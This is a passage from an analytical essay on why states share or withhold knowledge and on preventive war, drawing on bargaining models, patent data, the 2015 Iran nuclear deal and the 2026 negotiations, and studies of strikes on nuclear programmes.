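Suppose the laggard starts at 0.5 and the leader's payoff is 1.35. A partial transfer that lifts the laggard to 1 cuts the leader's payoff to 1.00, and one that lifts the laggard to 2 cuts it to 1.25. A full transfer, which makes the two countries equal, raises the payoff to 1.50. So a leader that shares a little at a time can do worse than one that shares everything or nothing. A leader whose rival can absorb only part of the technology faces the same problem, and Camacho and colleagues find that such a leader refuses to share more often.

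If the laggard starts at 0.2, even a full transfer hurts the leader, whose payoff falls from 1.80 to 1.50. Solving the formulas for the break-even point shows that when σ = 0, the leader refuses a full transfer to any rival with less than an eighth of its technology. When peace and conflict are equally likely (σ = 0.5), it refuses only if the rival has less than about a twentieth. Camacho and colleagues call this a "low-technology trap", in which the countries furthest behind are the least likely to receive the technology.

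The trap is a kind of commitment problem. When the laggard moves from 0.2 to 3, it gains 0.90 and the leader loses only 0.30, so the laggard could compensate the leader and still be better off. But before the transfer it has only 0.2 to offer, and afterwards nobody can make it keep a promise to compensate the leader.

Ceding resources would be worse for the leader than allowing copying, as in the simpler illustration. If, starting from α2 = 0.5, the leader gave the laggard 0.5 units of its own output capacity instead of letting it copy 0.5 units' worth of technology, the same formulas would put the leader's payoff at about 0.88, compared with 1.00 after copying. Camacho and colleagues draw a different contrast between the two kinds of transfer, based on Garfinkel and Syropoulos's earlier work on peace agreements. A gift of resources can support peace because it makes war less attractive to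 the poorer country. A donor that shares technology keeps its know-how, but sharing tends to make both countries arm more, so any conflict is more expensive.

Their model and the illustration with multiplied resources give very different results for small advanced states. Suppose, as before, that the leader has three times the technology and the laggard three times the resources. In the illustration, sharing the technology halves the leader's chance of winning. In their model with σ = 0, it doubles the leader's payoff, from 1.5 to 3, because the laggard becomes much richer but doesn't arm in proportion, while the leader puts everything into guns and takes half of a larger pool. Camacho and colleagues find that a leader always offers its technology to a rival with more than three times its resources.

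The disagreement is about whether the larger state would use its new capacity for war. The consequences of losing also matter. In the model, the loser gets a smaller share of one year's butter, but a state that could disappear might reasonably care more about its chance of winning than about the size of the pool.

Even the finding that a full transfer helps the leader depends on the assumption that butter output rises in proportion to the resources that go into it. When Camacho and colleagues assume diminishing returns instead, the laggard puts more of its new capacity into guns. If returns diminish strongly enough, every improvement in the laggard's technology hurts the leader, however close the two countries were at the start.

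More fundamentally, σ comes from outside the model, so neither country chooses whether to fight, and sharing technology can't make conflict more or less likely. The model also has only one period, so no shift in power is coming and no declining state has a reason to strike early. It can explain why states arm after a transfer and why a leader refuses to share, but not why anyone would start a war. The paper is also still a working paper, and the centre at Drexel University that issued an earlier version warns that papers in its series haven't been peer reviewed.

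### Evidence from patents

Camacho and colleagues test their predictions with the number of patents that inventors from one country took out in another between 1995 and 2018, which gives them about 62,000 observations. They define leaders as countries in the top half of the world's patent rankings and laggards as those in the bottom half. They use sanctions between two countries as a sign of potential conflict.

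Sanctions alone have little effect on patent flows. But when there are sanctions between a leader and a laggard, a larger gap in patents is associated with fewer patents going from the leader to the laggard. In Camacho and colleagues' main estimate, doubling the gap is associated with about 6% fewer. Laggards with more patents of their own receive more, and the paper treats those patents as a sign that the laggard can absorb more.

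Both results match the theory's predictions. The gap result mostly holds up under other definitions of leaders and laggards, but I don't consider it certain.

Camacho and colleagues' estimate of the gap's effect is only an eighth as large, and barely significant, before they add the laggard's own patents to the equation. Sanctions may also restrict technology transfers directly, without the reasoning about arms that the model describes. Patents are public and mostly protect products in foreign markets, so they are a poor measure of the secrets a government might share or withhold. Camacho and colleagues also tried replacing sanctions with a measure of strategic rivalry between states, but it gave them only 75 non-zero observations.

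Another working paper, *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, has similar findings. It reports that technology flows between countries fall far more with geopolitical distance than goods trade does, and that this drop has grown steeper since 2017. In its model, a government that cares only about consumption has no reason to restrict technology exports, even when relations between the United States and China worsen permanently, so controls need some other motive, such as national security.

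### Is a military lead itself rival?

One objection is that states want knowledge in order to be ahead, and two states can't both be ahead of each other. A giver that shares its best design keeps the design but loses its lead, so it may have given up what matters to it. *Sharing Vulcan's Secrets* (Sand 2021) starts from a similar idea, that technology is a large part of national power, so a state that shares it makes other states more powerful.

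Firms face the same problem. *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (2025) includes a model in which an international firm can teach its method to a local competitor selling the same product. Teaching lowers the competitor's costs and leaves the teacher's unchanged. If demand (net of tax) is 5 in the model's units, a full transfer cuts the teacher's profit from 4 to about 2.8 and raises the competitor's from 1 to about 2.8. Joint profit rises, so the local government can use tax rebates to compensate the teacher. If demand is 2, the teacher's profit falls from 1 to 0.44 and joint profit falls from 1 to 0.89, so the competitor's gain is too small to compensate the teacher for losing its lead.

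The objection is correct about the odds of winning a war. Two states' chances always add up to one, so whatever the receiver gains the giver loses, whether the object is land or knowledge. But the comparison between copying and ceding already accounts for this loss. A giver that starts at 60 against 40 has a 0.60 chance of winning. If it shares its whole lead as knowledge, the two states become equal and its chance falls to 0.50. If it cedes the same 20 units as land, its chance falls to 0.40, which is twice as large a drop.

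Sharing knowledge also weakens the giver only against the state that receives it, at least until the knowledge spreads. Chadefaux pointed out that a state with two neighbours becomes weaker against one when it gives land to the other. Suppose the giver has a second neighbour, also with a strength of 40. If the giver cedes ten units to the first, its chance against the second falls from 0.60 to about 0.56. If it shares knowledge with the first instead, its chance against the second stays at 0.60.

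The objection has more force when being ahead gives a state an advantage that a small change in the odds doesn't capture. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig finds that the more powerful a state is relative to a possible recipient, the less likely it is to provide sensitive nuclear help (his work is summarised in Good Authority's *Why do states share nuclear secrets*). He explains that a nuclear-armed recipient limits what a stronger state can do with its conventional forces. The stronger state would keep its own weapons and the knowledge to build them, but it would lose its freedom to use force against the recipient, and two states can't both have that freedom against each other.

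### Civilian and military knowledge

Knowledge can also change how much there is to divide. A better crop or a cheaper way to make steel raises the receiver's output without lowering the giver's, so the two sides have more to share. A better missile design raises the receiver's chance of winning without adding to what the two sides can divide.

Camacho and colleagues find that when the technology is purely military, the leader always loses from the laggard's progress. The laggard may spend less on arms, but total arms spending rises and total butter falls. When the technology is purely civilian, the leader is always willing to share it, but the laggard may refuse. With better civilian technology, the laggard gives up more butter for each gun, so it arms less and the leader arms more. The laggard may then lose more in the contest than it gains in butter. This is most likely when the laggard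 is far behind.

In Powell's terms, civilian knowledge adds to the bargaining surplus. In the earlier case, where state 1's chance of winning was about to rise from 0.3 to 0.5, state 2 attacked because it could get 0.63 by fighting and state 1 could credibly leave it only 0.55. If the shift instead comes from shared knowledge that also makes the pie 15% larger, state 1 can leave state 2 about 0.633, which is just enough to keep the peace.

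This only works if state 2 would miss out on the larger pie by fighting. State 2 already has the knowledge, so if it wins, it may be able to apply that knowledge to everything it captures. If so, fighting is also worth 15% more, about 0.72, and state 2 attacks as before. Only the gains that war would prevent help keep the peace, such as output that depends on the other side's willing workers or on trade between the two states.

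A larger prize can even make an attack more tempting. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) models a rising and a declining power with a trade barrier between them, where the rising power will soon be more likely to win a trade war. Removing the barrier would make both richer, but it would also give the declining power more to win by starting a trade war before the shift. The rising power may therefore keep the barrier and accept a poorer peace to discourage an attack. By the same logic, a state might hold back useful civilian knowledge to avoid becoming a more valuable target.

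States can also trade one kind of knowledge for restraint over another. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) model two states racing to develop a transformative form of AI, the technology race mentioned earlier. The knowledge exchanged is non-rival, so the leader can share its discoveries with the laggard and still keep them. Each unit of knowledge has a fixed value. The leader gets all of it while only the leader has the unit, and the two split it equally once both do. Sharing a unit therefore moves half its value to the laggard and creates no new value, much as the objection about leads would suggest.

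The two may still agree to share, because racing is costly and new technologies sometimes cause accidents that hurt both. In the deal Stafford and Trager examine, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it passes on one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, they go back to racing permanently.

Stafford and Trager argue that this deal can hold where payments would not. If the leader paid the laggard over time to stay out of the race, it would stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch, and the laggard, foreseeing this, would not agree. A single large payment at the start would also fail, because the laggard could take it and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. Because knowledge is non-rival, the leader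 can keep the laggard close without falling back itself.

Whether the deal holds depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one worked case, it holds only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one, the laggard would rather try to overtake. If it is three or more, the leader has so little to fear from a race that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

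## What changes when a concession cannot be withdrawn or surrendered?

A later war can recover a ceded province but not a copied design, because an army that occupies the receiver's laboratories can't make the receiver's engineers forget what they have learned. The comparison of copied knowledge with ceded land assumed that war could recover either one.

A state that appeases another by sharing knowledge can't take that knowledge back if the deal goes wrong. A rising state that wants to reassure its neighbour can scrap its ships, but it will still know how to build them.

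### When recall is worth nothing

In Fearon's basic game, it makes no difference whether the giver can take back a concession, because war eliminates the loser. If the giver wins, the receiver can no longer use what it learned. If the giver loses, it can't take anything back anyway.

No territory is returned peacefully, because the border only moves in one direction. A state that had the right to recall its concessions would therefore never do so. Fearon notes that other bargaining procedures could in theory move the border back and forth, but he finds this implausible, and it would be wasteful for states that dislike risk.

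The ability to withdraw a concession starts to matter when wars can end with both states surviving, when the giver can threaten withdrawal, or when the giver doesn't know what the receiver wants.

### When the giver would want its concession back

Fearon briefly describes a version of his game in which war moves the border to a point that depends on the balance of power, rather than eliminating a state, and the two states then go on bargaining. He reports that the results for land are very similar. If a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, a war in this version undoes the latest seizure, and the state that lost the land also regains the power that went with it.

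A limited war can recover ceded land but not shared knowledge. In the earlier example, the giver had a strength of 60 and the receiver 40, and they became equal after the giver either ceded ten units of land or shared 20 units of knowledge. If the giver ceded land, retaking the ten units restores its 60% chance of winning. If it shared knowledge, both states stay at a strength of 60, and the giver would have to seize 12 units of the receiver's land to regain that 60% chance, making the strengths 72 and 48. The receiver would probably resist losing land the giver never held harder than it would resist returning a recent gain.

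A giver may also want to use recall to enforce a promise. In another invented case, the giver hands over a province that yields 0.05 per period, and the receiver promises in return to stay out of a dispute. Breaking the promise would bring the receiver a one-time gain of 0.3. With δ = 0.9, losing the province from the next period on would reduce its payoff by 0.05 × 0.9/0.1 = 0.45, so it keeps the promise. If the object were knowledge with the same yield, the receiver could still use it after breaking the promise, so it would break the promise for any gain. The threat works only if the giver is willing to retake the province, and it won't be if retaking it would leave the giver worse off than the breach does.

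The benefit of being able to take back a concession is clearest when the giver doesn't know what the receiver wants. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that the receiver will turn out to be hostile and use the object to do 0.3 worth of damage, and that the giver will find out before the damage happens. If the object is land, the giver can retake it, losing 0.1 in the process, so its expected loss from conceding is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. If the object is knowledge, the giver can't take it back or prevent the damage, so its expected loss is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The giver will therefore want three times as much in return for knowledge as for land, and will refuse if the receiver can't offer that much.

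In the appeasement case, the giver concedes to avoid a war. If it would lose 0.08 by going to war now, it will concede the land but fight rather than concede the knowledge.

Land loses this advantage if it is hard to retake. If trying to retake it lowers the ceding side's payoff by 0.1 and succeeds only half the time, the expected loss from ceding land rises to 0.10. If the attempt would succeed less than a third of the time, it isn't worth making, and ceding land is as risky as ceding knowledge. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. When Hitler took more of the country the next year, they had no easy way to get the land back.

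Being able to take back a concession can also threaten peace, because retaking land usually means fighting. In the example, the two states have a 40% chance of a small fight after one concedes land and no reason to fight after one concedes knowledge. So when a concession cannot be taken back, war is more likely before it is made, but a war of recovery is less likely afterward. Which effect is larger depends on how many givers refuse and how many of those refusals end in war.

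None of this would happen if the giver knew the receiver's aims from the start, as the giver does in Fearon's model. The extra risk arises because the giver is unsure of those aims and also cannot recover the concession.

### Giving up power to reassure a rival

In the reassurance case, the rising state would like to give something up. Chadefaux proves that two states never fight over territory if they can also trade military resources, but his two-period game makes such trades easy. A state's share of the resources determines its chance of winning a war in the next period, the resources have no other value, and the states can divide them as finely as they like.

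Suppose the rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war now and a 70% chance in the next period, both states weigh the two periods equally, and war costs each of them 0.1.

1. By fighting now, the declining state can get 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3.
2. If it waits, it can get the whole territory today, worth 1, and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 tomorrow. The total is 1.2, so it fights.
3. Now suppose the rising state gives up enough resources that its chance tomorrow will be only 50%. The declining state can expect 0.4 tomorrow, so a share of 0.9 today is enough to keep the peace.
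4. The rising state keeps 0.1 today and 0.6 tomorrow, for a total of 0.7. Fighting would have brought it only 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5.

The rising state gains by weakening itself, as long as it can bring its future chance of winning down to 60% or less.

Knowledge is the obvious difficulty because a state can't give it up. Chadefaux's doctoral dissertation, *Negotiating Power* (2009), listed intangible capabilities among the few things that could still cause war in his model. He later argued that a state can still cut the material forces that make its knowledge useful, pointing out that Luxembourg could never rival Russia militarily, whatever its technology.

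### Can a state give up weapons instead of knowledge?

Chadefaux illustrates this with the formula

p = M^a I^(1−a),

where M stands for material capabilities, I for immaterial ones such as knowledge, and a for how much the material ones matter. A state that can't reduce I can still bring p down to any level it likes by reducing M.

This is mathematically correct, but the cut may have to be enormous. If I stays the same, multiplying p by a fraction f requires multiplying M by f^(1/a). The table applies this to the rising state in the example, which has to lower its chance from 0.7 to 0.6, and to a state that has to halve its chance.

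| Weight of material power (a) | Material forces it can keep when p falls from 0.7 to 0.6 | Material forces it can keep when p halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 82% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 3% (1/32) |

If power is mostly material, the state can reassure its neighbour by giving up a modest part of its forces, but if power depends mostly on knowledge, it has to scrap nearly all of them to halve its chance of winning. That would also leave it weak against its other rivals, which Chadefaux shows can be reason enough to fight instead.

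Knowledge also helps a state rebuild what it gave up, which the formula leaves out. In the earlier example, the rising state cut its future chance of winning to 50%. If its engineers can restore enough of its forces to bring that chance back to 65% before the next round of bargaining, the declining state can expect only 0.25 tomorrow. Even with the whole territory today, it gets 1.25, less than the 1.3 it can get by fighting. Surrendering weapons prevents war only if rebuilding them takes longer than the declining state needs to respond.

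Rebuilding also restores power faster when knowledge matters more. If a state with a = 0.2 has cut its forces to 1/32 of their old size and rebuilds them to a quarter, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 76% of the original level. With a = 0.5, a state that has cut its forces to a quarter also starts at 50%, but adding the same amount of material brings it back to only 68%.

Chadefaux's historical cases mostly involve things that a rival can see and count, such as warships, missiles and troops. Even so, some of these concessions were easy to reverse. He notes that the French prime minister, René Viviani, ordered troops on 30 July 1914 to pull back ten kilometres from the German border, but that General Joffre later reversed the order.

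The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 is closer to the problem of knowledge. France and Germany kept their industrial skills and factories, but they put coal and steel, which any war effort needed, under a common authority. The authority could fine members but could not force them to comply. Chadefaux thinks its main value was early warning, since repeated breaches of such precise rules would have had to be deliberate. The members also wanted a trading bloc, so we can't tell from this case how much reassurance they would have accepted for its own sake.

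Domestic politics can undo this kind of reassurance. In 1930 an attacker tried to kill Japanese Prime Minister Hamaguchi after he signed a naval treaty that many in the army and on the right saw as treason. Chadefaux adds that a declining state may not trust a disarmament schedule if a new leader could abandon it. Retained knowledge makes this problem worse, because the new leader inherits the ability to rebuild along with the treaty.

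Nuclear weapons seem to be the best case for Chadefaux's reply. A state can't make a bomb without fissile material, however much it knows, so a rival that controls the material seems to control the danger.

### The 2015 Iran deal

In the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It was a reassurance bargain, although Iran's rivals had also put the country under heavy pressure.

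Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising this share, and a bomb needs roughly 90%. Breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Obama administration estimated that Iran's breakout time before the deal was two to three months. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, the limits on enrichment were meant to keep breakout time at a year or more for ten years.

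Some of Iran's nuclear concessions were much easier to undo than others. *Annex I*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists Iran's commitments in detail.

| What Iran had | What it agreed to | What undoing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 kg of low-enriched uranium | Keep 300 kg, and dilute or sell the rest | Enriching the uranium again |
| Roughly three times as many centrifuges as the deal allowed | Run 5,060 at its Natanz plant and store the excess under inspection | Taking machines out of storage |
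| An unfinished reactor at Arak that could have made plutonium for weapons | Fill the openings of the reactor vessel with concrete and rebuild to a safer design | Building a new vessel |
| Experience with newer centrifuges | Test small numbers under limits | Nothing, since Iran kept the experience |

The nuclear deal let Iran continue its centrifuge research. For ten years, Iran could keep testing four newer models with uranium, as long as it didn't accumulate enriched uranium. For the two most advanced cascades, or linked groups of machines, it had to pipe the enriched and depleted uranium back together, so the tests left no enriched product. Iran could still learn how well the machines worked. It could also design new types on computers, though it needed approval to build a prototype. The main text, *JCPOA*, limited some research for eight years and then allowed "gradual evolution, at a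 reasonable pace".

Iran accepted some limits on learning. It promised not to use computer models to simulate nuclear explosions and, for 15 years, not to do research on uranium or plutonium metal. Such limits can slow a state's learning, but they can't remove knowledge it already has.

The same physical limits become weaker as centrifuges improve. Suppose a newer model does four times the work of the old one. If 5,060 old machines need a year to make enough material for a bomb, the same number of new ones would need three months. To restore the full year, a deal would have to cut the total to 1,265 machines. In practice, then, Chadefaux's reply means that a state can offset its knowledge by giving up more hardware, but has to give up still more with each advance in research.

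The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later far exceeded the deal's limits. By mid-2025 Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Experts cited in Fox News' *Strikes may set Iran back — but likely won't end nuclear program* estimated that the final step to weapons grade could take weeks, though building a usable weapon would take longer.

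It's hard to say how much of that change came from knowledge. Most enrichment work is done at the lower levels, so a stock at 60% would shorten breakout time even with old centrifuges. A new deal could remove that stock, as the last one removed most of the low-enriched uranium, but not what Iran learned about building and running better centrifuges. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, argued in March 2026 that American and Israeli strikes would not end the programme, and he included expertise built up over decades among the things Iran had.

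The same worry has come up in the 2026 negotiations. Outlook India's *Iran Nuclear Deal* reports that Vice President JD Vance asked whether Iran could try to rebuild its enrichment capacity in five years, after Trump has left office. It also reports that Iran refused in October to send any enriched uranium abroad, but didn't rule out diluting it at home under international supervision.

What is done with the uranium matters a good deal. If Iran diluted all 441 kg to 3.67%, the limit in the 2015 deal, by mixing it with natural uranium, it would have nearly 9,000 kg of low-enriched uranium, close to what it held before 2015 and many times the 300 kg the deal allowed. Iran would be much further from a bomb than it is with a stock at 60%, but much of the enrichment work would already be done. Diluting the stock to the natural level or shipping it out would avoid leaving Iran with that work done.

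By November 2026, the two sides had moved closer to having Iran dilute its uranium at home. Weiss (2026), in *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*, relays an Al Arabiya report, based on unnamed sources, of a proposal under which Iran would dilute its 60% enriched uranium, keep enriching to 3.67% and let IAEA inspectors return. The conditions for their return were still unsettled, and they matter because the agency had by September been unable to verify Iran's programme for over a year, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *IAEA's Grossi*.

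### Substitutes for recall

A giver that can't take knowledge back can sometimes arrange the deal so that it doesn't need to.

A supplier can provide the benefit of a technology without leaving the dangerous part with the receiver. Spent reactor fuel contains plutonium, which a state can separate and use in a bomb. Under the 2015 deal, Iran agreed to ship all spent fuel from the rebuilt Arak reactor abroad for as long as the reactor ran, normally within a year of unloading it. Iran could then use the reactor for research and medical isotopes without building up a stock of plutonium. This arrangement, called fuel take-back, works because fuel is a physical object, but the receiver still keeps the experience of running a reactor.

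The parties can also change the form of what they hand over. Enriched uranium that Iran had made into reactor fuel didn't count towards the 300 kg limit if technical experts agreed that Iran couldn't easily turn it back into the gas that centrifuges use. The deal suggested adding impurities to the fuel to make this harder.

Staged delivery limits how much the giver can lose. The other parties promised Iran that if no commercial supplier would sell it fuel for its research reactor in Tehran, they would provide uranium enriched to 19.75% in batches of about 5 kg. They would send each batch only after the IAEA had checked that Iran had made the previous one into fuel or into targets for producing isotopes. A batch contains less than 1 kg of uranium-235, while the IAEA's benchmark for a bomb made from highly enriched uranium is 25 kg.

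In the earlier example of a possibly hostile receiver, suppose the giver delivers the knowledge in ten equal parts, each of which could do 0.03 of damage. If a hostile receiver misuses the first part and the giver then stops, the expected loss is 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012, compared with 0.04 for ceding land. But a patient hostile receiver can behave well until it has everything, and the expected loss is then 0.12 again. Staged delivery is therefore safer than ceding land only if a hostile receiver reveals its hostility before it has received about a third of the knowledge.

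Uranium suits this method because each batch is useful as fuel, and inspectors can see what happens to it. Part of a weapon design may be useless without the rest, so a hostile receiver has no reason to misuse it early, and the giver learns nothing from the receiver's good behaviour. Once the giver delivers the last part, it has nothing left to withhold. Stafford and Trager's deal between rival AI developers avoids this problem because the leader keeps making new discoveries to share. A supplier whose experts work in the receiver's country can also call them home, though that helps only while the receiver still needs them.

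A state that accepts a promise it can't enforce may want to make its own concessions reversible. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) describes a June memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The memorandum expired in August without a full agreement.

The drawback is that a concession the United States can withdraw is worth less to Iran. If Iran expects a 30% chance that sanctions will return immediately, a waiver is worth only 70% of permanent relief to it, so it will offer less in return. This may help explain why Iran refuses to send its uranium abroad. From Iran's point of view, the uranium would be gone for good, while the United States could reimpose sanctions at any time, as it did after leaving the 2015 deal.

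A draft from October 2026 was meant to deal with this by matching each side's steps. India TV's *Shifting uranium stockpile abroad, reopening Hormuz within 7 days*, again relaying Al Arabiya, reported that an independent body would check compliance before each new phase and that China might act as guarantor. The November proposal would also have released $6 billion to $9 billion in frozen Iranian funds once the two sides reached a deal. Unlike a waiver, this concession would be hard for the United States to take back once Iran had spent the money.

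## Can force stop a rival that already has the knowledge?

A state can retake a province by force, but it cannot take back a design that its rival has copied. Bombing the rival's laboratories usually only delays the rival until it rebuilds them, so the value of the attack depends on how long the delay lasts.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose a rival is about to get a new weapon, and let L be everything the threatened state would lose from now on if the rival had that weapon for ever. An attack postpones the loss by T years. The state avoids the first T years of losses but still faces the rest, which are worth δ^T × L today. The delay is therefore worth L(1 − δ^T), and an attack that costs C is worthwhile if

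L(1 − δ^T) > C.

This illustrative condition applies the usual discounting to an attack whose effect wears off. It doesn't come from a published model. The table uses δ = 0.9 per year.

| What the attack achieves | Value as a share of the stake L |
|---|---|
| Six months' delay | 0.05 |
| Two years' delay | 0.19 |
| Five years' delay | 0.41 |
| Ten years' delay | 0.65 |
| Land retaken for good | 1 |

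A state would sacrifice more than five times as much to retake land for good as to delay a rival by two years, and the gap is wider for more patient states. If the loss is 1 per year and the discount factor δ is 0.9, retaking the land is worth 10 and a two-year delay is worth 1.9. If δ is 0.99, retaking the land is worth 100 and the delay is worth 1.99.

The state can strike again whenever the rival has rebuilt. Striking every T years forever costs C + δ^T C + δ^2T C + ..., which sums to C/(1 − δ^T), and avoids the whole loss L. This is worthwhile if L > C/(1 − δ^T), the same condition as for a single strike. If each strike delays the rival by two years and costs a tenth of L, the series costs 0.53 of L and is worthwhile. It is not worthwhile if each strike costs a fifth of L, because the series then costs 1.05 of L.

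So if a single strike isn't worth making, a series of strikes isn't either. In practice, later strikes are likely to be less worthwhile than the first, because the rival can bury its facilities, spread them out and keep spare parts.

### When an attack is most tempting

Before a rival has mastered a technology, an attacker may be able to destroy something the rival can't replace, such as an imported reactor, which might delay it by ten years. Once the rival's own engineers can rebuild what they lose, the same attack might delay it by only two years, and the attack's value falls from 0.65 of the stake to 0.19. We should therefore expect the incentive to attack to be greatest before the rival acquires the knowledge. With land, a successful recapture is worth as much as holding on would have been, although the odds of winning may be worse.

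It's less obvious how long before acquisition the attacker should strike. Suppose the rival is six years from a weapon, and an attack at any time would delay it by eight years. Attacking now or in five years brings the same benefit, so the attacker should wait and put off the losses from fighting. But suppose the rival learns enough in those five years that a late attack would delay it by only two. Discounted to today, the benefit is 0.30 of the stake for the early attack and 0.10 for the late one. If attacking now is worth the losses, it is then also better than waiting.

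Total war is the main exception. If the attacker eliminates the rival state, or replaces its government with one that doesn't want the weapon, the engineers may still know how to build it, but no hostile government can put them to work. The winner may also gain their knowledge. *The long history of assassinating nuclear scientists*, published by Inkstick, describes how Allied and Soviet forces raced to capture Germany's scientists during the Second World War, partly for their own nuclear programmes.

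This can make total war more attractive than a limited attack. Suppose a strike would cost a quarter of the stake and gain the state two years, worth only 0.19 of the stake. Total war would cost half the stake and succeed 80% of the time, so it would be worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the state should choose it over the strike. If the object were land that a limited war could retake with the same 80% chance, at a cost of a quarter of the stake, the state would prefer the limited war, which would be worth 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55.

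But most wars end short of total military victory. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, count 67 such endings among 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991. They use this to criticise the standard commitment-problem account, because it isn't clear what the fighting settled if both states survive and the shift in power is still coming. Their own model explains how fighting can settle a war when the problem is the advantage of a surprise attack, which lasts for one battle. The fighting can destroy so much that neither side gains by continuing. That explanation doesn't help much when the loser will recover and still knows how to build the weapon.

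### Bas and Coe's model of spreading weapons

Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, model how the spread of a new military technology can cause preventive war. Two states, A and B, divide a stake worth 1 in every period. They take turns making offers, and the state receiving an offer can accept it, reject it peacefully or go to war. The winner of a war takes the whole stake forever, and the war costs the two sides cA and cB in every later period. After each peaceful round, a state without the technology may acquire it by chance, which neither side controls. Bas and Coe assume that the states can't monitor each other well enough to enforce an arms-control agreement.

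Suppose that only A has the technology. A would win a war with probability p10 now and p11 once both have it, and B has a chance λ of acquiring it in each period. War follows if

[δ/(1 − δ)] × λ × [(p10 − p11) − (cA + cB)] > 1 − p10 + cA.

The left side is A's expected loss from sharing the technology with B, minus the cost of war. The right side is what B can offer to prevent the war. B can offer at most the entire stake until it gets the technology, which gives A more during that time than A could expect from fighting.

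For instance, let δ = 0.9 and let war cost each side 0.05. If A would win 90% of the time while it has a monopoly and 50% afterwards, it attacks when B's chance of getting the technology is more than about 6% per period. If A's monopoly gives it only a 70% chance of winning, the threshold rises to about 39%. If the fall in A's chance of winning is smaller than the total cost of war, A never attacks, however soon B will catch up.

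In many cases λ rises over time as the rival makes progress. Bas and Coe show that A may then prefer to delay war and attack only when B is close to success. Waiting is risky because B might succeed sooner than A expects, and it gives B a reason to hide its progress. If A could see B's progress perfectly, it would attack at the last moment, when λ is 1, but if it has to guess, it may never be sure enough to attack.

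Once both states have the technology, the model predicts peace because A no longer has a further shift in power to fear, even though war would still give the winner everything. The delay condition also predicts peace, but because attacks no longer achieve much. Bas and Coe recognise that a limited attack might have to be repeated, but they leave such attacks out because they think these would happen for the same reasons as war. They seem right about motives, but when the rival can rebuild, a limited attack may not be worthwhile even though a decisive war would be.

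Bas and Coe apply the model to three cases.

In the Musket Wars in early 19th-century New Zealand, northern Māori tribes got muskets from European traders and attacked tribes that had none. The wars lasted almost 30 years and, by some estimates, cut the Māori population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe argue that the armed tribes attacked because they expected others to get muskets soon. But muskets also made raids easier and safer for the attacker, which could explain much of the fighting even without that expectation. And the armed tribes often drove out, enslaved or destroyed their enemies, so they didn't have to worry about a defeated rival catching up later.

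The second case is the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. American officials seriously considered attacking the Soviet Union before it got the bomb. Most historians explain their restraint by the military or moral cost of such a war. Bas and Coe add that the Americans thought they had time. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely test a bomb by 1953, with a low chance of a test in 1951 or 1952, but the test came in 1949. The United States then rearmed in about two years, which suggests that it could have prepared for war earlier if it had seen the need. Bas and Coe admit that they can't tell from their model whether cost alone would have prevented an attack.

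The third is the Six-Day War of 1967, which began before either Israel or Egypt had a deliverable nuclear weapon. In the model, a state may attack at this stage if its rival is much more likely to get the technology first. Israel's programme was well ahead of Egypt's, so Egypt had a motive to attack. Some recent historians argue that Israel struck first because it feared an Egyptian attack on its reactor at Dimona. Other historians dispute this, and Bas and Coe use the case only to illustrate the model's logic.

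### Deterring a threat or eliminating it

A state might also attack without expecting any shift in power, simply because living with a rival is expensive. This was Eisenhower's worry in 1953, and Powell models it by letting two states divide their resources between arms and consumption. The resources add up to 1, and the states spend m1 and m2 on arms in each period. A state that eliminates its rival takes over the rival's resources and no longer needs to arm. If the states are very patient, at least one of them prefers war when

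d < m1 + m2 + (1 − d) × (the advantage of attacking).

Here d is the fraction of resources that war destroys. The advantage of attacking is the difference between state 1's chance of winning if it arms for an attack and its chance if state 2 does so instead. Suppose each state spends 8% of total resources on arms. If war would destroy 15%, one of them prefers to fight even with no advantage from attacking, because keeping the peace uses 16% on arms between them. If war would destroy 20%, they stay at peace unless the advantage of attacking is more than five percentage points.

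In Powell's model, the winner of a war never has to arm again. But if the rival survives and can rebuild, the winner saves on deterrence only until the threat returns. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9 and deterrence costing 0.05 per year, eliminating the rival for good would save 0.5, but a two-year delay would save less than 0.1. Even that may overstate the saving, because a state that has just bombed its rival will probably spend more on defence. Powell's argument therefore gives a state a reason to fight a total war over knowledge, but only a weak reason to launch a limited strike.

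### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Most of the evidence on whether such strikes work comes from nuclear programmes. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) statistically compared every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities, or seriously considered it, with cases where neither happened. States were more likely to attack or seriously consider it if they had fought the other state before, if that state was highly autocratic, or if the two had divergent foreign-policy interests. Neither the risk of retaliation nor the prospect of international condemnation seemed to deter them.

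The effect of past violence is the best documented of these. Fuhrmann and Kreps report a coefficient nearly three times its standard error, and Fox and colleagues got the same coefficient when they reran the original code in 2020. The rerun confirms the calculation, but it doesn't show that past violence caused the attacks.

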